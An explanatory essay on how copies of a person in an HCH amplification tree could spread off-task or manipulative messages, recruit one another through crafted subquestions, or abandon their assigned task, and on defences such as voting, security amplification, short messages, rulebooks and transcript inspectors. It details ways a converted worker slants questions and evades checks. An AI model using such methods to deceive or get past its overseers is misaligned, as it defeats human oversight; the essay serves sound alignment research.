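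Making the workers a thousand times less likely to deviate lets the tree grow only ten levels deeper before one off-task message is expected to arrive. If one leaf in a thousand writes such a message, the expected number of arrivals reaches one at depth ten. If one leaf in a million does, it reaches one at depth twenty. Christiano uses the one-in-a-million rate as an illustration, imagining that on one day in a million a copy of him might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn.

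In a very deep tree, whether messages reach the top depends mainly on whether f is above or below a dividing line, which is 0.5 when each worker asks two questions. Rohin Shah pointed out that a hundred rounds of amplification in such a tree approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, and he thought that such a size might allow strategies no human organisation has. If one leaf in a million writes a message in a tree that size, practically none will reach the top when f is 0.4, but the expected number is about 83 when f is 0.6.

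### Selection without a culprit

Wentworth gave his example in response to Wei Dai, who suspected that real organisations fail largely because their members want different things, which should not be a problem among copies of one person. Wentworth replied that failure doesn't require bad intentions. Readers forward some messages more readily than others, and those are mostly the ones that reach the top. He calls a message's tendency to be passed on its memetic fitness, which need not have anything to do with truth. In an exponentially large tree, he argued, the messages that reach the root may have been selected for memetic fitness from an enormous number of others.

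The effect could be strong. Suppose readers forward dull off-task messages 30 per cent of the time and gripping ones 60 per cent of the time, and only one message in a thousand is gripping to begin with. Each level doubles the ratio of gripping messages to dull ones, so gripping messages make up 6 per cent of arrivals at depth six and 80 per cent at depth twelve. This can happen without any worker having studied what persuades people, because thousands of workers each try something and readers forward the gripping messages more often.

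Wentworth compared this to an argument about markets in *Unconscious Economics*, which describes three ways incentives shape behaviour: people consciously pursue a reward, they drift towards whatever has worked for them before, or those who already behave in the rewarded way come to dominate. If a video site pays by the view, creators whose titles are naturally a little more sensational get more views and more influence, even if nobody changes how they write. Similarly, pushy salespeople may rise in a firm that pays by the sale, and then sincerely choose policies that suit people like them.

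Unlike successful creators and salespeople, who stay around and gain influence, a worker in the basic tree writes one answer and has no further part, so selection there can act only on the messages. Wentworth thought that in versions where a parent can return to the same worker, selection would also act on people in the ordinary way.

He also expected well-meaning workers to contribute to the process. People tend to leave out evidence against their own conclusions without quite deciding to, and a claim without its caveats is easier to pass on. The bankruptcy story is more alarming without the detail that it came from a driver who overheard it in the canteen, and even a worker who sincerely believed the story might leave that out.

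Selection can also favour the truth if readers are slightly better than chance at telling good warnings from bad ones. If readers at each level forward 60 per cent of true messages and 50 per cent of false ones, a true message is about nine times as likely to get through twelve levels. Wentworth's worry therefore applies most to subjects on which a false message can be at least as convincing as a true one. People would also most like a large tree's help with these subjects, since they can't easily check the answers themselves.

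### Competition, copies and rewriting

The formula p(bf)^d ignores how messages affect each other. In practice a parent's answer has limited room, and two urgent warnings in the same answer weaken each other. Suppose each parent can forward at most one off-task message, and picks one if several seem worth forwarding. With the same numbers as in the table, the chance that the root gives an off-task answer is still 6 per cent at depth six, because messages are so rare that two hardly ever reach the same parent. At depth twelve the chance is 83 per cent instead of 98, and it never exceeds about 91 per cent at any depth.

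Competition thus limits how many messages arrive, but it doesn't move the dividing line at f = 1/b. It also favours exaggeration, because a message now has to seem more important than its rivals as well as worth forwarding. Ordinary answers compete for the same space, and here an honest task has an advantage, because the parent still has to answer the question it was asked. A deviator can get around this by answering the question properly and adding the warning at the end.

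The assumption that readers decide independently is much less safe when they are copies of one person. Suppose half of all off-task messages convince every copy who reads them and the other half convince none. The average f is still 0.5, but a single message now reaches the top of a tree of any depth half the time. At depth twelve, the expected number of arrivals rises from about four to more than 8,000, if there is room for them. Real copies would fall between full independence and full agreement, since each reads the message while working on a different question.

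The formula also assumes that a message stays the same on its way up, but parents write their own answers. They shorten a message, soften it, merge it with other material or explain it better. Much of this will weaken the message, but a parent who believes the warning will naturally keep the points that persuaded them and drop the rest, and the grandparent may do the same. Honest readers can therefore improve a deviator's argument, using knowledge of the people above them that the deviator never had. A persuaded parent might also write different questions for their other children, which would spread the problem downward.

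### Patterns that repair themselves

Charlie Steiner, another AI safety researcher, asked what could survive so much rewriting. He borrowed the idea of an attractor from the mathematics of repeated processes. In HCH, an attractor is a set of texts, small compared with all possible texts, such that a person who reads one writes another from the same set. In his example, if reading very sad text reliably makes a person write very sad text, the sadness persists even though the words change each time.

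This definition fits questions passed down the tree better than answers passed up. The first question a worker asks depends only on the question they received, so the sequence of first questions is one function applied repeatedly. An answer also depends on the worker's own question and the replies of other children. Steiner therefore uses a looser notion for answers, the probable attractor, which is a set of texts where reading one member usually leads a worker to produce another, whatever else the worker is reading.

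Such a pattern may last for a limited number of levels or indefinitely. A pattern with a 10 per cent chance of disappearing at each level has a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting fifty levels. But if that risk halves at each level, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the pattern has about an 81 per cent chance of surviving any number of levels. Steiner notes that a pattern can last forever if the chance of passing it on approaches certainty quickly enough. This could happen if a claim gained credibility each time it was repeated.

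For a pattern to last, people's normal habits must repair it as they pass it on, so that a slightly damaged version moves back toward the original. Steiner therefore thought that a precisely designed pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes its viewer would make a very poor attractor, since one small copying error could ruin it. The "universal answer" that cousin_it imagined, which makes every reader return it unchanged, would be similarly fragile if a parent paraphrased it. Steiner expected the most durable attractors to look like "ordinary human nature, just turned up to 11".

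He offered four guesses about what they might be, and called them pure speculation.

- A way of framing a problem can reinforce itself. If the first report discusses the bus contract as a question of loyalty to a local firm, later workers may go on doing so, though they would have taken to another framing just as easily.
- A convincing argument for doing something else, or an apparent solution to the whole problem, can spread through normal reasoning. Wentworth's urgent message belongs here.
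- A style or mood can pass from one text to the next, as with the very sad text. Steiner wondered whether anyone had data on how well emotions survive a game of telephone.
- Some material tempts people to break a sensible rule they had set themselves, such as a joke too funny not to share or a seductive conspiracy theory.

Only the last of these seemed to him bad in itself. He worried that patterns which last a long time do so because of human psychological weaknesses, and have no particular connection with good reasoning. Such patterns could make the answers worse even if nobody meant any harm. He considered the hopeful possibility that careful answers encourage more careful answers, but saw no reason to expect a single pattern of good reasoning to suit every question.

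His account suggests that the urgent message may be a poor choice for a deviating worker. A middle worker can see that a warning about bankruptcy doesn't belong in a report on complaints, but is less likely to notice that the report describes every complaint as trouble any operator would have. A report framed this way still answers the question, so nobody has to decide whether to forward something off-task, and a middle worker who summarises it will probably keep the framing. But the framing gives the deviator less control, since a general sense that all bus companies are alike won't necessarily lead the root to renew.

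Steiner pointed out that attractors dominate the results only if the tree is deep compared with the number of steps a pattern needs to establish itself. The idea is also little help in predicting the results if there are vast numbers of tiny attractors. With two levels above the leaves, the bus tree is probably too shallow for a pattern to form on the way up, although a single persuasive message could still get through.

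The root can make the problem worse by asking for surprises. Steiner considered a worker at the top who knows they may be stuck in an unproductive way of thinking and asks the tree for any argument that might change their mind. He expected the tree to return attractors rather than the truth, and concluded that on philosophical questions the result would depend heavily on luck. In the earlier arithmetic, a root who asks "What am I missing?" pushes f towards 1, because almost every urgent message becomes relevant to the task. But a root who doesn't ask such questions keeps their original blind spots.

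### Whether voting removes them

Christiano had described a version of the same danger. He wrote that even if every worker cooperates, the group exerts selection pressure on the patterns that spread through it, and those patterns might become powerful and pursue their own goals. This claim is stronger than Steiner's, because a sad tone makes the answers worse, while the patterns Christiano describes would steer them towards some result, as a deviating worker would, without any worker intending it.

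He thought that applying reliability and security amplification to groups as well as individuals could probably solve the problem. But he admitted that the tools for analysing it were missing and that he found the subject confusing.

The arithmetic gives his hope some support. Suppose three people, deciding independently, vote on whether to forward each off-task message. If each would forward it with probability f, the majority does so with probability 3f² − 2f³. Voting therefore lowers an f of 0.3 to about 0.22. With four subquestions per worker, bf drops from 1.2 to about 0.86, and messages that would have multiplied with depth die out instead. But when f is above one half, voting raises it, just as voting makes errors more common on questions that most workers get wrong. Voting therefore helps the messages that most readers would accept, which selection was already favouring.

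### Experiments and watchful readers

A commenter in the 2022 debate suggested that HCH is especially exposed because its workers rarely test anything against the world. They asked Wentworth whether the tree would still go wrong if its workers were in a science laboratory and could run experiments on a good share of the subquestions. Wentworth replied that copies of himself would mostly refuse to work in an HCH tree. He pictured them in something more like a society, with small teams, forums and bounties for solving problems. He would be much more optimistic about that society if it could run experiments, but he didn't regard a lack of them as fatal, since existing knowledge of the world contains far more information than any experiment ever run. Without experiments, though, he thought his copies would have to spend much of their effort staying grounded.

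The effect could be large for claims that a worker can test. For example, a call to the rival's bank might stop the bankruptcy story. If every parent has a 60 per cent chance of being able to test a false message, and a test always exposes it, f falls from 0.5 to 0.2. With four subquestions per worker, bf is then 0.8, and the expected number of false arrivals at depth twelve drops from 4.1 to less than 0.0001.

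Many persuasive messages make no testable claim, though. If half the off-task messages are like this and tests remove the other half, about two will still arrive at depth twelve. Those two will be appeals to loyalty, fairness or distant dangers, which tests can't check. Wentworth also doubted that people would use tests impartially. He expected workers to avoid experiments that might prove them wrong, and to blame bad results on somebody else's subquestion. If they succeed in shifting the blame, the claim continues up the tree.

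Warning the workers takes less effort. Wentworth thought this kind of selection probably wouldn't cripple a society of his copies, because they would be looking out for it. He wasn't confident, though, and he was more pessimistic about copies of most other people. He also distrusted his own optimism, saying that most people probably think an organisation staffed by their copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are probably wrong. Watchful workers in a basic tree would have a harder job than his copies, because the workers can't question one another.

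Watchfulness works by lowering f, and a strict rule against forwarding anything off-task would bring it close to zero, but the rule would also stop true warnings. If the rival really is about to go bankrupt and only the leaf studying complaints has heard about it, a town with strict middle workers will sign the new contract anyway. As a compromise, parents could report that a child has raised a matter outside the question, without repeating the argument. The root could then ask somebody else to look into the rival's finances. This wouldn't help against a framing, since a parent would have to notice it first.

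### The same risk in ordinary research

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, answered Steiner with a more general argument. One purpose of a tree of imitated people is to work out how to make AI systems do what people want. Kosoy argued that if researchers could plausibly find a solution themselves, a sufficiently reliable imitation of them, given more time, should find it too. If the imitation is bound to end up in some strange attractor, so is the researchers' own work.

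She saw ways the comparison might fail. The imitation might work differently from real research, for instance because each worker has only two weeks and forgets everything afterwards. She didn't think this was serious if a worker could learn the background in one week and spend the other on new work. Splitting a problem into small pieces seemed to her a bigger difference, but she thought an imitation could do without it. Reliable imitation might also be harder than some other approach, or come too late to be useful.

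Steiner agreed that a normal human life can be seen as a process with probable attractors, but he named three differences that could make the tree worse. All its workers have the same psychology, which should make attractors larger, longer-lasting and stranger. The workers can pass very little information to each other, whereas a person passes nearly everything in their head on to themselves the next day. And each worker is expected to produce an answer, which nobody expects from an ordinary day's thinking.

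Kosoy thought the third difference wasn't real, because the workers can decide what counts as an answer. A worker could receive the question "What are the most useful thoughts I can come up with in N rounds?" If N is 1, they think for their allotted time and write down the results. Otherwise they ask a copy for the best thoughts from N − 1 rounds, study the reply and use the remaining time to improve it. This loses the time needed to read the earlier work and any intuitions its author couldn't put into words. She also suggested imitating several people together, perhaps a whole research community, to avoid relying on a single psychology. Steiner accepted that all these problems had fairly obvious solutions with true imitations of humans, but he expected more difficulty with AI systems trained to approximate HCH.

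In Kosoy's chain, unlike the trees above, each worker consults only one other, so b is 1 and bf can't exceed 1. If a fraction p of the workers write an off-task message, the expected number that come out at the end is less than p/(1 − f), however long the chain. With p = 0.001 and f = 0.5, the limit is 0.002. A chain never collects thousands of competing messages from which the most gripping can emerge, but it is still vulnerable to a self-repairing pattern. If f is 0.99, the limit rises to 0.1, and a pattern that workers never drop will reach the end wherever it enters.

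Her argument is therefore most convincing for a long chain of patient workers, which resembles one person thinking for years, and weaker for a wide tree of short tasks. Ordinary research also involves many people and produces many fashionable mistakes, but researchers can question one another for as long as they like, return to a claim after a year and remember who was wrong last time. A parent in the basic tree has one message from a worker it doesn't know and must decide within minutes whether to pass it on.

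## A converted researcher who writes questions for those below

A worker has to read a question before deciding whether to trust it, so anyone who writes questions is sure to be read. David Udell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, asked what would happen if something a researcher read in the tree made them reconsider their goals. He pictured HCH as a building in which copies of one researcher work in separate rooms and send each other questions by pneumatic tube.

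Suppose a copy several rooms down reads an argument that turns him against the organisation waiting outside for the final answer. Udell worried mainly about the answers this copy would send up. But the copy also writes questions for the rooms below, where people will assume he is a colleague working on the same problem.

Udell calls a question adversarial if it changes a researcher's goals so much that they stop answering in good faith. A researcher might come across one by accident, but Udell thinks such questions are far more dangerous when someone supplies them on purpose. Ten books that a determined opponent recommends are more likely to convert a reader than ten picked at random from a library. A converted researcher who writes questions for the workers below can choose ones meant to convert them too.

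### What might convert a worker

Udell considered three kinds of adversarial question. The most familiar contains an ideological argument. Political manifestos have persuaded many people to give up their old goals and recruit others. Udell thought the risk manageable if the organisation chose its researcher carefully, warned him, and had him work in a professional frame of mind.

Threats worried him more. A researcher might run a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, to check his ideas for unforeseen consequences. The program might return a valid proof that somebody would simulate many copies of him and torture them unless he acted in a certain way. If he could find no mistake, he would probably comply. Nobody has yet met a convincing threat of this kind, which suggests that such threats are rare among the ideas people have explored so far. But the researchers in a very large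 tree would explore many more ideas.

The last kind may not express an idea at all. Flashing lights can cause a seizure in someone with epilepsy, and Udell thought some short strings of text could probably rewire a person's goals, since brains did not evolve to be secure. Very few strings would do this, but an unrestricted computer search might find one.

Charlie Steiner replied that such inputs are almost impossible to eliminate but matter little unless a powerful adversary is looking for them. Udell agreed, as long as the tree doesn't create its own adversaries. A converted worker is such an adversary, though perhaps a weak one. People have written few texts that reliably convert careful readers. A worker with 15 minutes and no special tools is unlikely to produce another, but one who can run a search program has a better chance.

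### What the writer of a question controls

A middle worker decides how many subquestions to ask, what each covers and how to word it. Suppose a pamphlet has persuaded the cost worker in the bus tree that changing operator would betray the town's older residents. Of twenty towns that recently changed operator, five spent more than they had planned. An honest cost worker would ask about all twenty, but this one picks three of the five that overspent and asks a different leaf about each. All three leaves answer accurately, and they agree only because of how the cost worker chose the towns. The cost worker can still truthfully tell the root that three workers who never spoke to each other all found overspending.

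A bad split can do harm even when nobody intends it. In an example of Christiano's, the first subquestion is what the user wants, and the second is what behaviour would be best according to the answer. Both seem innocent, but the second worker is pursuing a description of the user's wishes, which may be wrong, and no longer has any reason to check with the user. Christiano thought workers would need to understand this danger well enough to avoid such splits, but a deviator who understood it could choose them deliberately.

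Recruiting the leaves would go further, even though the cost worker can already falsify their reports without help, since in the basic tree those reports reach the root only through the cost worker. Recruits can spend their time finding the most persuasive message to send up, and they can support a lie if somebody investigates. Suppose the town compares two trees. If one cost worker invents a figure, the two cost workers disagree while their leaves agree, which exposes the culprit. If a recruited leaf reports the false figure, the search leads to the leaf instead.

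### How far recruitment spreads

The recruitment probability q is the chance that one crafted subquestion recruits the worker who reads it. Suppose each recruit in turn writes b crafted subquestions, and each subquestion independently recruits its reader with probability q. The expected number of recruits k levels below the first deviator is then (bq)^k. The table uses b = 4.

| q | One level down | Two levels down | Three levels down | Total over three levels | Total over ten levels |
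|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 2,046 |

Recruitment dies out when q is below 1/b and grows with each level when q is above it. At q = 0.1, the first deviator has a 66 per cent chance of recruiting none of their children. At q = 0.5, deviators recruit on average 14 of the 84 workers over three levels.

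The dividing line moves if workers can choose how many subquestions to ask. At q = 0.1, a deviator who asks twenty instead of four recruits two children on average, and if the recruits also ask twenty, the number of recruits doubles at every level. A tree therefore needs a fixed maximum number of subquestions per worker. A patient deviator may also recruit more children than the formula suggests. In the basic tree, a parent can't try a second argument on the same child, but it can use one child's reply to improve the question for the next.

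The large totals apply only to deviators with many levels below them, and few workers are that high in the tree. Each worker has at most one ancestor k levels up, and if that ancestor deviates, the chance that recruitment reaches the worker is q^k. So if the deviator is equally likely to be anyone in the tree, the expected number of recruits is less than q + q² + q³ + …, which equals q/(1 − q), whatever the tree's width or depth. For q = 0.5, the expected number is less than one. In a tree with b = 4 and d = 6, a deviating root expects 126 recruits, but the average over all 5,461 positions is 0.98.

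An organiser who can vouch for only a few people should therefore put them near the top. The average also doesn't show that recruits cluster. Four siblings under the same deviator can go wrong together, so a vote among them protects less than a vote among four workers from different branches.

### Siblings and cousins

A deviator can reach a sibling only if their shared parent passes the message on. It can reach a cousin only if its own parent, their shared grandparent, and the cousin's parent all pass the message on.

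If each worker between the deviator and the final reader passes on the message with probability 0.5, and the final reader joins with probability 0.5, the deviator has a 25 per cent chance of recruiting a given sibling and a 6 per cent chance of recruiting a given cousin. With b = 4, a worker deep in the tree has 3 siblings, 12 cousins and 48 second cousins. If every worker who sends the message down sends it to all their other children, the deviator can expect 0.75 recruits in each group. If the pass-on probability falls to 0.3, the expected numbers are 0.45, 0.16 and 0.06. The threshold for sideways spread is 1/√b, or 0.5 here, compared with 1/b, or 0.25, for recruitment spreading down from a deviator. The sideways threshold is higher because each step to more distant relatives reaches four times as many readers but needs two more workers to pass the message on, whereas each level down needs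 only one more recruit.

To influence the leaf who looks up rival prices, the leaf who studies complaints must get a message to the cost worker before the cost worker writes the question about rival prices. An organiser can prevent this by having every parent send out all their subquestions before reading any answers, but then no question can build on an earlier answer. In strong HCH, the route is much shorter, since a parent can put two children in touch with each other.

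### Security amplification

Christiano proposed security amplification to deal with arguments that convert whoever reads them. Reliability amplification can't stop these arguments, because ten copies of a person who read the same argument would all become saboteurs. Security amplification aims to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes a worker stop cooperating.

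The plan relies on splitting complex questions into simpler ones until only basic questions remain. Suppose the basic questions have complexity at most k₀, and the simplest attack on one person has complexity kᴬ. If kᴬ is greater than k₀, the basic questions are all too simple to contain an attack. When a question complex enough to contain one arrives from outside, the workers split it up, so none of them reads the whole attack. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on a person. Christiano hoped that building groups out of groups would keep increasing the complexity an attack needs, until nobody could construct one that succeeds.

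To define complexity, he imagined ways of picking a question at random without any bad intent. He might type random characters, ask about an event in his life, or divide all possible questions into categories and flip coins to choose among them. Half the time, he would pick a random question, imagine a group answering it, and take one of the subquestions. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces question Q, then the complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log µ(Q). With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and each further bit makes a question half as common.

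This makes a subquestion simple if it could come from many different parents. A worker might ask when some event happened in order to find out whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose every question leads to N subquestions, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to the subquestion Q′. Then

µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N,

because the process uses this method half the time and then picks one of the N subquestions.

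With 16 subquestions, 2N is 32. If only one parent could lead to Q′, the formula allows Q′ to be almost 32 times rarer than its parent, which would make it about 5 bits more complex. If 32 equally common parents could lead to Q′, it is more common than any of them, and therefore simpler. So a subquestion has to lose about 5 bits of information about its parent, leaving someone who sees it with at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent. "What would other operators charge?" could come from almost any town with a bus contract, but adding "to replace the firm that kept our buses running through the flood" narrows it to one town.

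Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and expected somebody to find a better one. He was more confident about testing whether simple questions are safe. One person who writes a random question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people produce about 2 million. He suspected that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so testing the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions seemed feasible. He would have been surprised if such a search turned up an attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but he felt quite unsafe assuming that 10³⁰ questions contained none.

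Even if a test finds no question that converts its reader, some risk remains in the largest trees. If one question in 100 million converts its reader, a random sample of 100 million has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such question. In a tree of 1.1 billion workers who receive similar questions, about eleven would be converted.

### When the deviator does the splitting

The inequality for µ(Q′) covers only subquestions that cooperative workers write. A converted worker can ask something that no cooperative worker would ever ask, and the inequality doesn't limit how complex that question may be. Complexity here measures how hard it is to find an attack by sampling, but a converted worker may already have one. The text that converted them might turn up only once in 10³⁰ random questions, but its rarity doesn't matter if they can copy it into a subquestion. Security amplification can therefore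 make the first conversion less likely without slowing the spread that follows.

Christiano set out to show that the group cooperates as long as every member does, and left the occasional member who doesn't to reliability amplification. Three workers could draft the subquestions together and vote on them before sending any. A single deviating worker would then have to get a manipulative question past two honest colleagues. They might miss a slanted choice of towns, but they would probably notice a manifesto written into a question.

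Meta-execution, the splitting procedure Christiano proposed, offers another defence because the worker who receives a message splits it up without seeing its text. They see something like "the sentence with this list of words", decide how to process the list, and delegate the individual words to others. Christiano imagines a worker who fails on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one worker sees "not" and another sees "solitaire", and the group might work out what the sentence means without anyone reading the phrase. If a deviator sends the phrase to a child, honest workers below will take it apart, as the original argument requires.

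Christiano also wanted to stop outsiders from tricking workers into writing the phrase themselves. If workers varied their wording at random, an attacker would find it hard to make any of them produce it. But a deviating worker can simply write it. Meta-execution therefore helps against a deviator only if the system enforces it for every message, including questions from a parent. One line of ordinary text would be enough to let the phrase through. Christiano later wrote that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

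### Short messages

The simplest way to make recruitment harder is to give workers less opportunity to persuade each other. William Saunders, who wrote an explanation of Christiano's approach, distinguished two kinds of worker. A high-bandwidth worker reads as much as they can in 15 minutes to a day. A low-bandwidth worker may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and has to pass on anything longer without looking at it. Saunders thought that one corrupted high-bandwidth worker could easily corrupt others. He also roughly converted Christiano's two numbers into message lengths.

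| Type of message | Length for 10⁸ possibilities | Length for 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

Udell reports that Christiano considered messages of up to about six common words to be safe. Udell agreed, and suggested that readers recall the last argument that really changed their mind about values and ask how long it was. But a word count can mislead when the writer is hostile. Typical English is predictable, so ten words of it carry only as much information as two words chosen freely. A deviator can choose freely, and six words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10²⁴ combinations. To stay below 10⁸ combinations with six words, the organiser would have to restrict the vocabulary to about 21 words.

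Testers could try every permitted message on a list that short. This would be a much stronger test than random sampling, because a deviator couldn't find a message that the testers had missed. At 30 seconds each, 100 million messages would take about 400 person-years of full-time work. The results would be most reliable for copies of the testers, because a message that is harmless to them might still convert someone else.

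Saunders pointed out that with so few inputs, one could record the person's response to each and replace the person with a table of those responses. A table has no aims that a message could change, so recruitment would be impossible, provided no harmful response got into the table. But the tree could then do only what can be done by repeatedly looking up short entries. Saunders thought people would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from that instead of learning to reason from humans in the usual sense. This made him more nervous about whether the whole approach could work.

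A translator relies on an understanding of whole sentences that they can't put into words, and a tree in which nobody reads a whole sentence loses it. Christiano accepted that after enough splitting, the group might know no French and have only advice such as consulting a dictionary. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he acknowledges that limiting what people read removes any knowledge they can use only on large inputs. He also warns that a team might still misbehave in unusual situations even when each member sees only safe messages.

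Christiano had some evidence that short messages could achieve more than one might expect. In a game he played three times, two debaters argued about the contents of a picture that the judge couldn't see. One debater might say the picture showed a cat because it had pointed ears, then support that claim by describing the lines that formed the ears, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge could check. Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily, which suggested that a tree could classify a picture without any worker seeing the whole picture.

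Short messages also make the tree larger, since the workers have to divide the same material into more pieces. If a length limit forces them to ask 16 subquestions instead of 4, the dividing line for recruitment falls from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent, so the limit helps only if it makes each message less than a quarter as persuasive. A larger tree also has more workers who might deviate.

Udell doubted that anyone could argue for a whole worldview in 280 characters. A commenter on Udell's account replied that the first message only has to prompt the reader to ask further questions whose answers continue the conversion. The commenter thought this would still be difficult, but much less obviously impossible.

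In the bus tree, the root might ask the cost worker whether a town can owe anything to a company. The question contains no argument and fits the limit. But a curious cost worker may ask the leaves for the best reasons on each side, and honest leaves will supply them. With ten subquestions, the replies can total 2,800 characters even if each one stays within the limit. That is about a page of argument, which the cost worker has asked for and will probably take seriously. A limit on everything a worker sees at one time would prevent this, but the worker would then have to combine answers without reading them all.

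### Rulebooks

Udell also proposed training the researcher, and any AI that imitates him, to follow a rulebook. One rule might forbid open-ended computer searches, which could produce hostile text. Others might require workers to reply "unable to safely answer" to questions about politics or decision theory. He thought the rules could be broad enough to work without anyone foreseeing each danger.

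A rulebook can protect the workers below one who has already changed sides, even though it won't restrain that worker. The town might tell its leaves to report facts and figures, ignore any reasons that come with a question, and send back any question written to persuade them. This lowers q even if the cost worker breaks every rule. But it wouldn't have helped with the three towns that overspent, because the questions about them were factual.

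The commenter doubted that an AI trained to follow the rules would always do so. It might later encounter stronger reasons for breaking a rule than any in its training, and its training data wouldn't show what to do. Some models would follow the rule and others wouldn't. It isn't obvious which would be better, since a sensible person should sometimes override any fixed set of rules. A similar problem affects a check that rejects messages unrelated to the task. The commenter argued that the check makes off-task approaches less effective without changing the worker's goals, so a determined worker will look for an approach that passes.

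Wei Dai objected that moral and social progress seem to require political questions, so a tree that refuses them can't help people become wiser as fast as they become more powerful. He also asked who would answer the questions about decision theory that arise in dealings with competitors. Udell accepted the first limitation, at least for an early system meant to help design a better one. He worried more about the second, because that design work might itself require decision theory. He hoped that careful people could avoid its most dangerous areas.

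Wei Dai also suggested that an adversary outside the tree could use a powerful search to find an innocent-looking message. Once inside the tree, the message might lead the workers to produce an adversarial question themselves, even if they all followed the rule against searches. Udell replied that he was imagining a time before such adversaries had access.

### Workers who read the transcripts

Another defence assigns each worker an inspector, who reads the record of the worker's research and looks for signs of changed aims. The system then removes any worker who shows them. This roughly doubles the number of workers. In a tree with b = 4 and q = 0.5, inspectors would have to stop more than half of all recruitments to keep the number of recruits from growing with each level. Inspectors may also deviate, and could then remove honest workers.

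Udell reports Christiano's intuition that such measures should remain effective as trees grow, because people who design defences deliberately use computing power more efficiently than hazards that arise by accident. This is less reassuring about a converted worker, who also acts deliberately. But the defenders usually have more people. In the bus tree, a deviating middle worker controls at most three others, and nine remain outside that branch.

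Reading the transcript is dangerous for an inspector because it may contain the text that converted the first worker. Saunders suggested having AI assistants debate whether a question is too manipulative for a person to read, with a human judge deciding. The commenter objected that a debater can win by using any means that convinces the judge, so the judge needs protection from the same kind of persuasion.

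Christiano developed the idea of inspection in *Universality and consequentialism within HCH*. According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, he was concerned that selection among the messages of 10¹⁰⁰ people could be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans. In his proposal, Filtered-HCH answers questions as HCH does, with help from smaller copies of itself, but before returning an answer it calls a second procedure, Filter, to examine the transcript. Filter calls Filtered-HCH for the best argument that something is wrong, and then for a judgment on whether, given this argument, the transcript should count as problematic. If it should, the symbol ⟂ replaces the answer. The checkers treat the transcript as untrusted, whereas the workers who produced it trusted each other's answers.

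Filter repeats the check three times and takes a majority vote. Suppose a computation goes bad with probability ε, and each check needs a computation m times as large. Each check then goes bad with probability about mε. Shah estimates that a bad computation gets through with probability about m²ε², ignoring constant factors. If m is 10 and ε is 0.01 per cent, that probability is one in a million. If ε is 1 per cent, it is also 1 per cent, so the checks don't help. Shah expected the vote to work much better here than in reliability amplification, because the checkers only have to answer yes or no.

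The scheme also has to deal with questions that make failure very likely, such as one from a converted worker. Christiano relies on universality for this, which roughly means that the checkers have all the knowledge contained in the computation they are checking. A plan to break the tree involves some knowledge of why it might work, so checkers who have that knowledge too should recognise the plan. Shah said he particularly didn't understand this part and wanted a concrete example of how a hostile plan could arise among workers who see only safe inputs.

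*Towards formalizing universality* makes the standard more precise by saying that one set of beliefs dominates another if we would still expect the first to be right whatever we learned about the two. If we trust the checkers in this way, we shouldn't expect a plan to trick them, though it still might. Christiano adds that someone who selects among many plans may find one that works, so the checkers would then need to dominate the whole process, including the selection. A tree with thousands of deviators, each trying something different, could amount to such a selection.

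A converted person is also harder to inspect than the patterns Christiano had in mind. Those patterns appear in the messages that honest workers exchange, so a full transcript contains them, but it may contain no sign of a person's motive. The cost worker's transcript shows three sensible questions about towns that overspent. To see the problem, an inspector has to ask how many other towns changed operator and look up the answer in a source the cost worker didn't choose.

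Christiano imagined an argument that would convince its reader, then somebody who studied a summary of how the reader evaluated it, then somebody who studied that second evaluation, and so on. No amount of security amplification would remove it. But he found it hard to think of a plainly bad argument like this, and wasn't sure that one which survived so much scrutiny would count as an attack.

A successful inspection can still give the deviator what they want. If Filter replaces the cost worker's report with ⟂, the root cannot report on cost. The company then keeps its contract if the town renews whenever the case for change is incomplete. To prevent this, the town would have to give the cost question to four new people and wait for their answer.

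## Copies of one person who abandon the task for the same reason

A worker with no hostile aim can abandon a task because they want what the asker wants. The commenter who criticised Udell's safeguards gave a deliberately contrived example, in which the person HCH copies knows that answering "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. If somebody asks for the capital of France, the person would write "42", so HCH will too if it works as intended.

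Almost anyone who asked the question would prefer this to getting the answer "Paris" and then having the world end. The worker has still deviated, because he acted on his own judgement instead of doing the assigned task, and a parent who receives "42" can't tell whether he had a good reason.

### Serving the task and serving the asker

The commenter said that people want a trustworthy worker both to do the assigned task as helpfully as possible and to do what the asker would want. These conflict when the asker wouldn't want the task done if they knew what the worker knows. HCH leans towards serving the asker's wishes, because Christiano proposed it as a model of a person's enlightened judgement, and a sensible person asked a trivial question during an emergency talks about the emergency.

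In the bus tree, suppose the leaf who looks up late buses finds a note in the depot's records that several buses have failing brakes. There is room for only a short answer, so the leaf writes about the brakes instead of the delays, and the town will be glad. The leaf who studies the drivers exaggerates the job losses, having decided that the town would regret putting forty families out of work if it thought properly about the decision. This leaf is also trying to serve the town, but the town might well disagree.

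Udell argued that if the chosen researcher wouldn't deliberately mislead the organisation, neither would an HCH modelled on him. The commenter replied that Udell was confusing values with goals. Copies may keep a person's values, but goals also depend on resources, and someone with a trillion dollars might do things they would never do otherwise. A researcher with a billion assistants might decide there was too little time to persuade people honestly.

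The question might also be a poor one. If answering a better question would do a thousand times as much good, a well-meaning worker will want to answer that one. He may not have room to answer the assigned question too, because thousands of others could also matter more.

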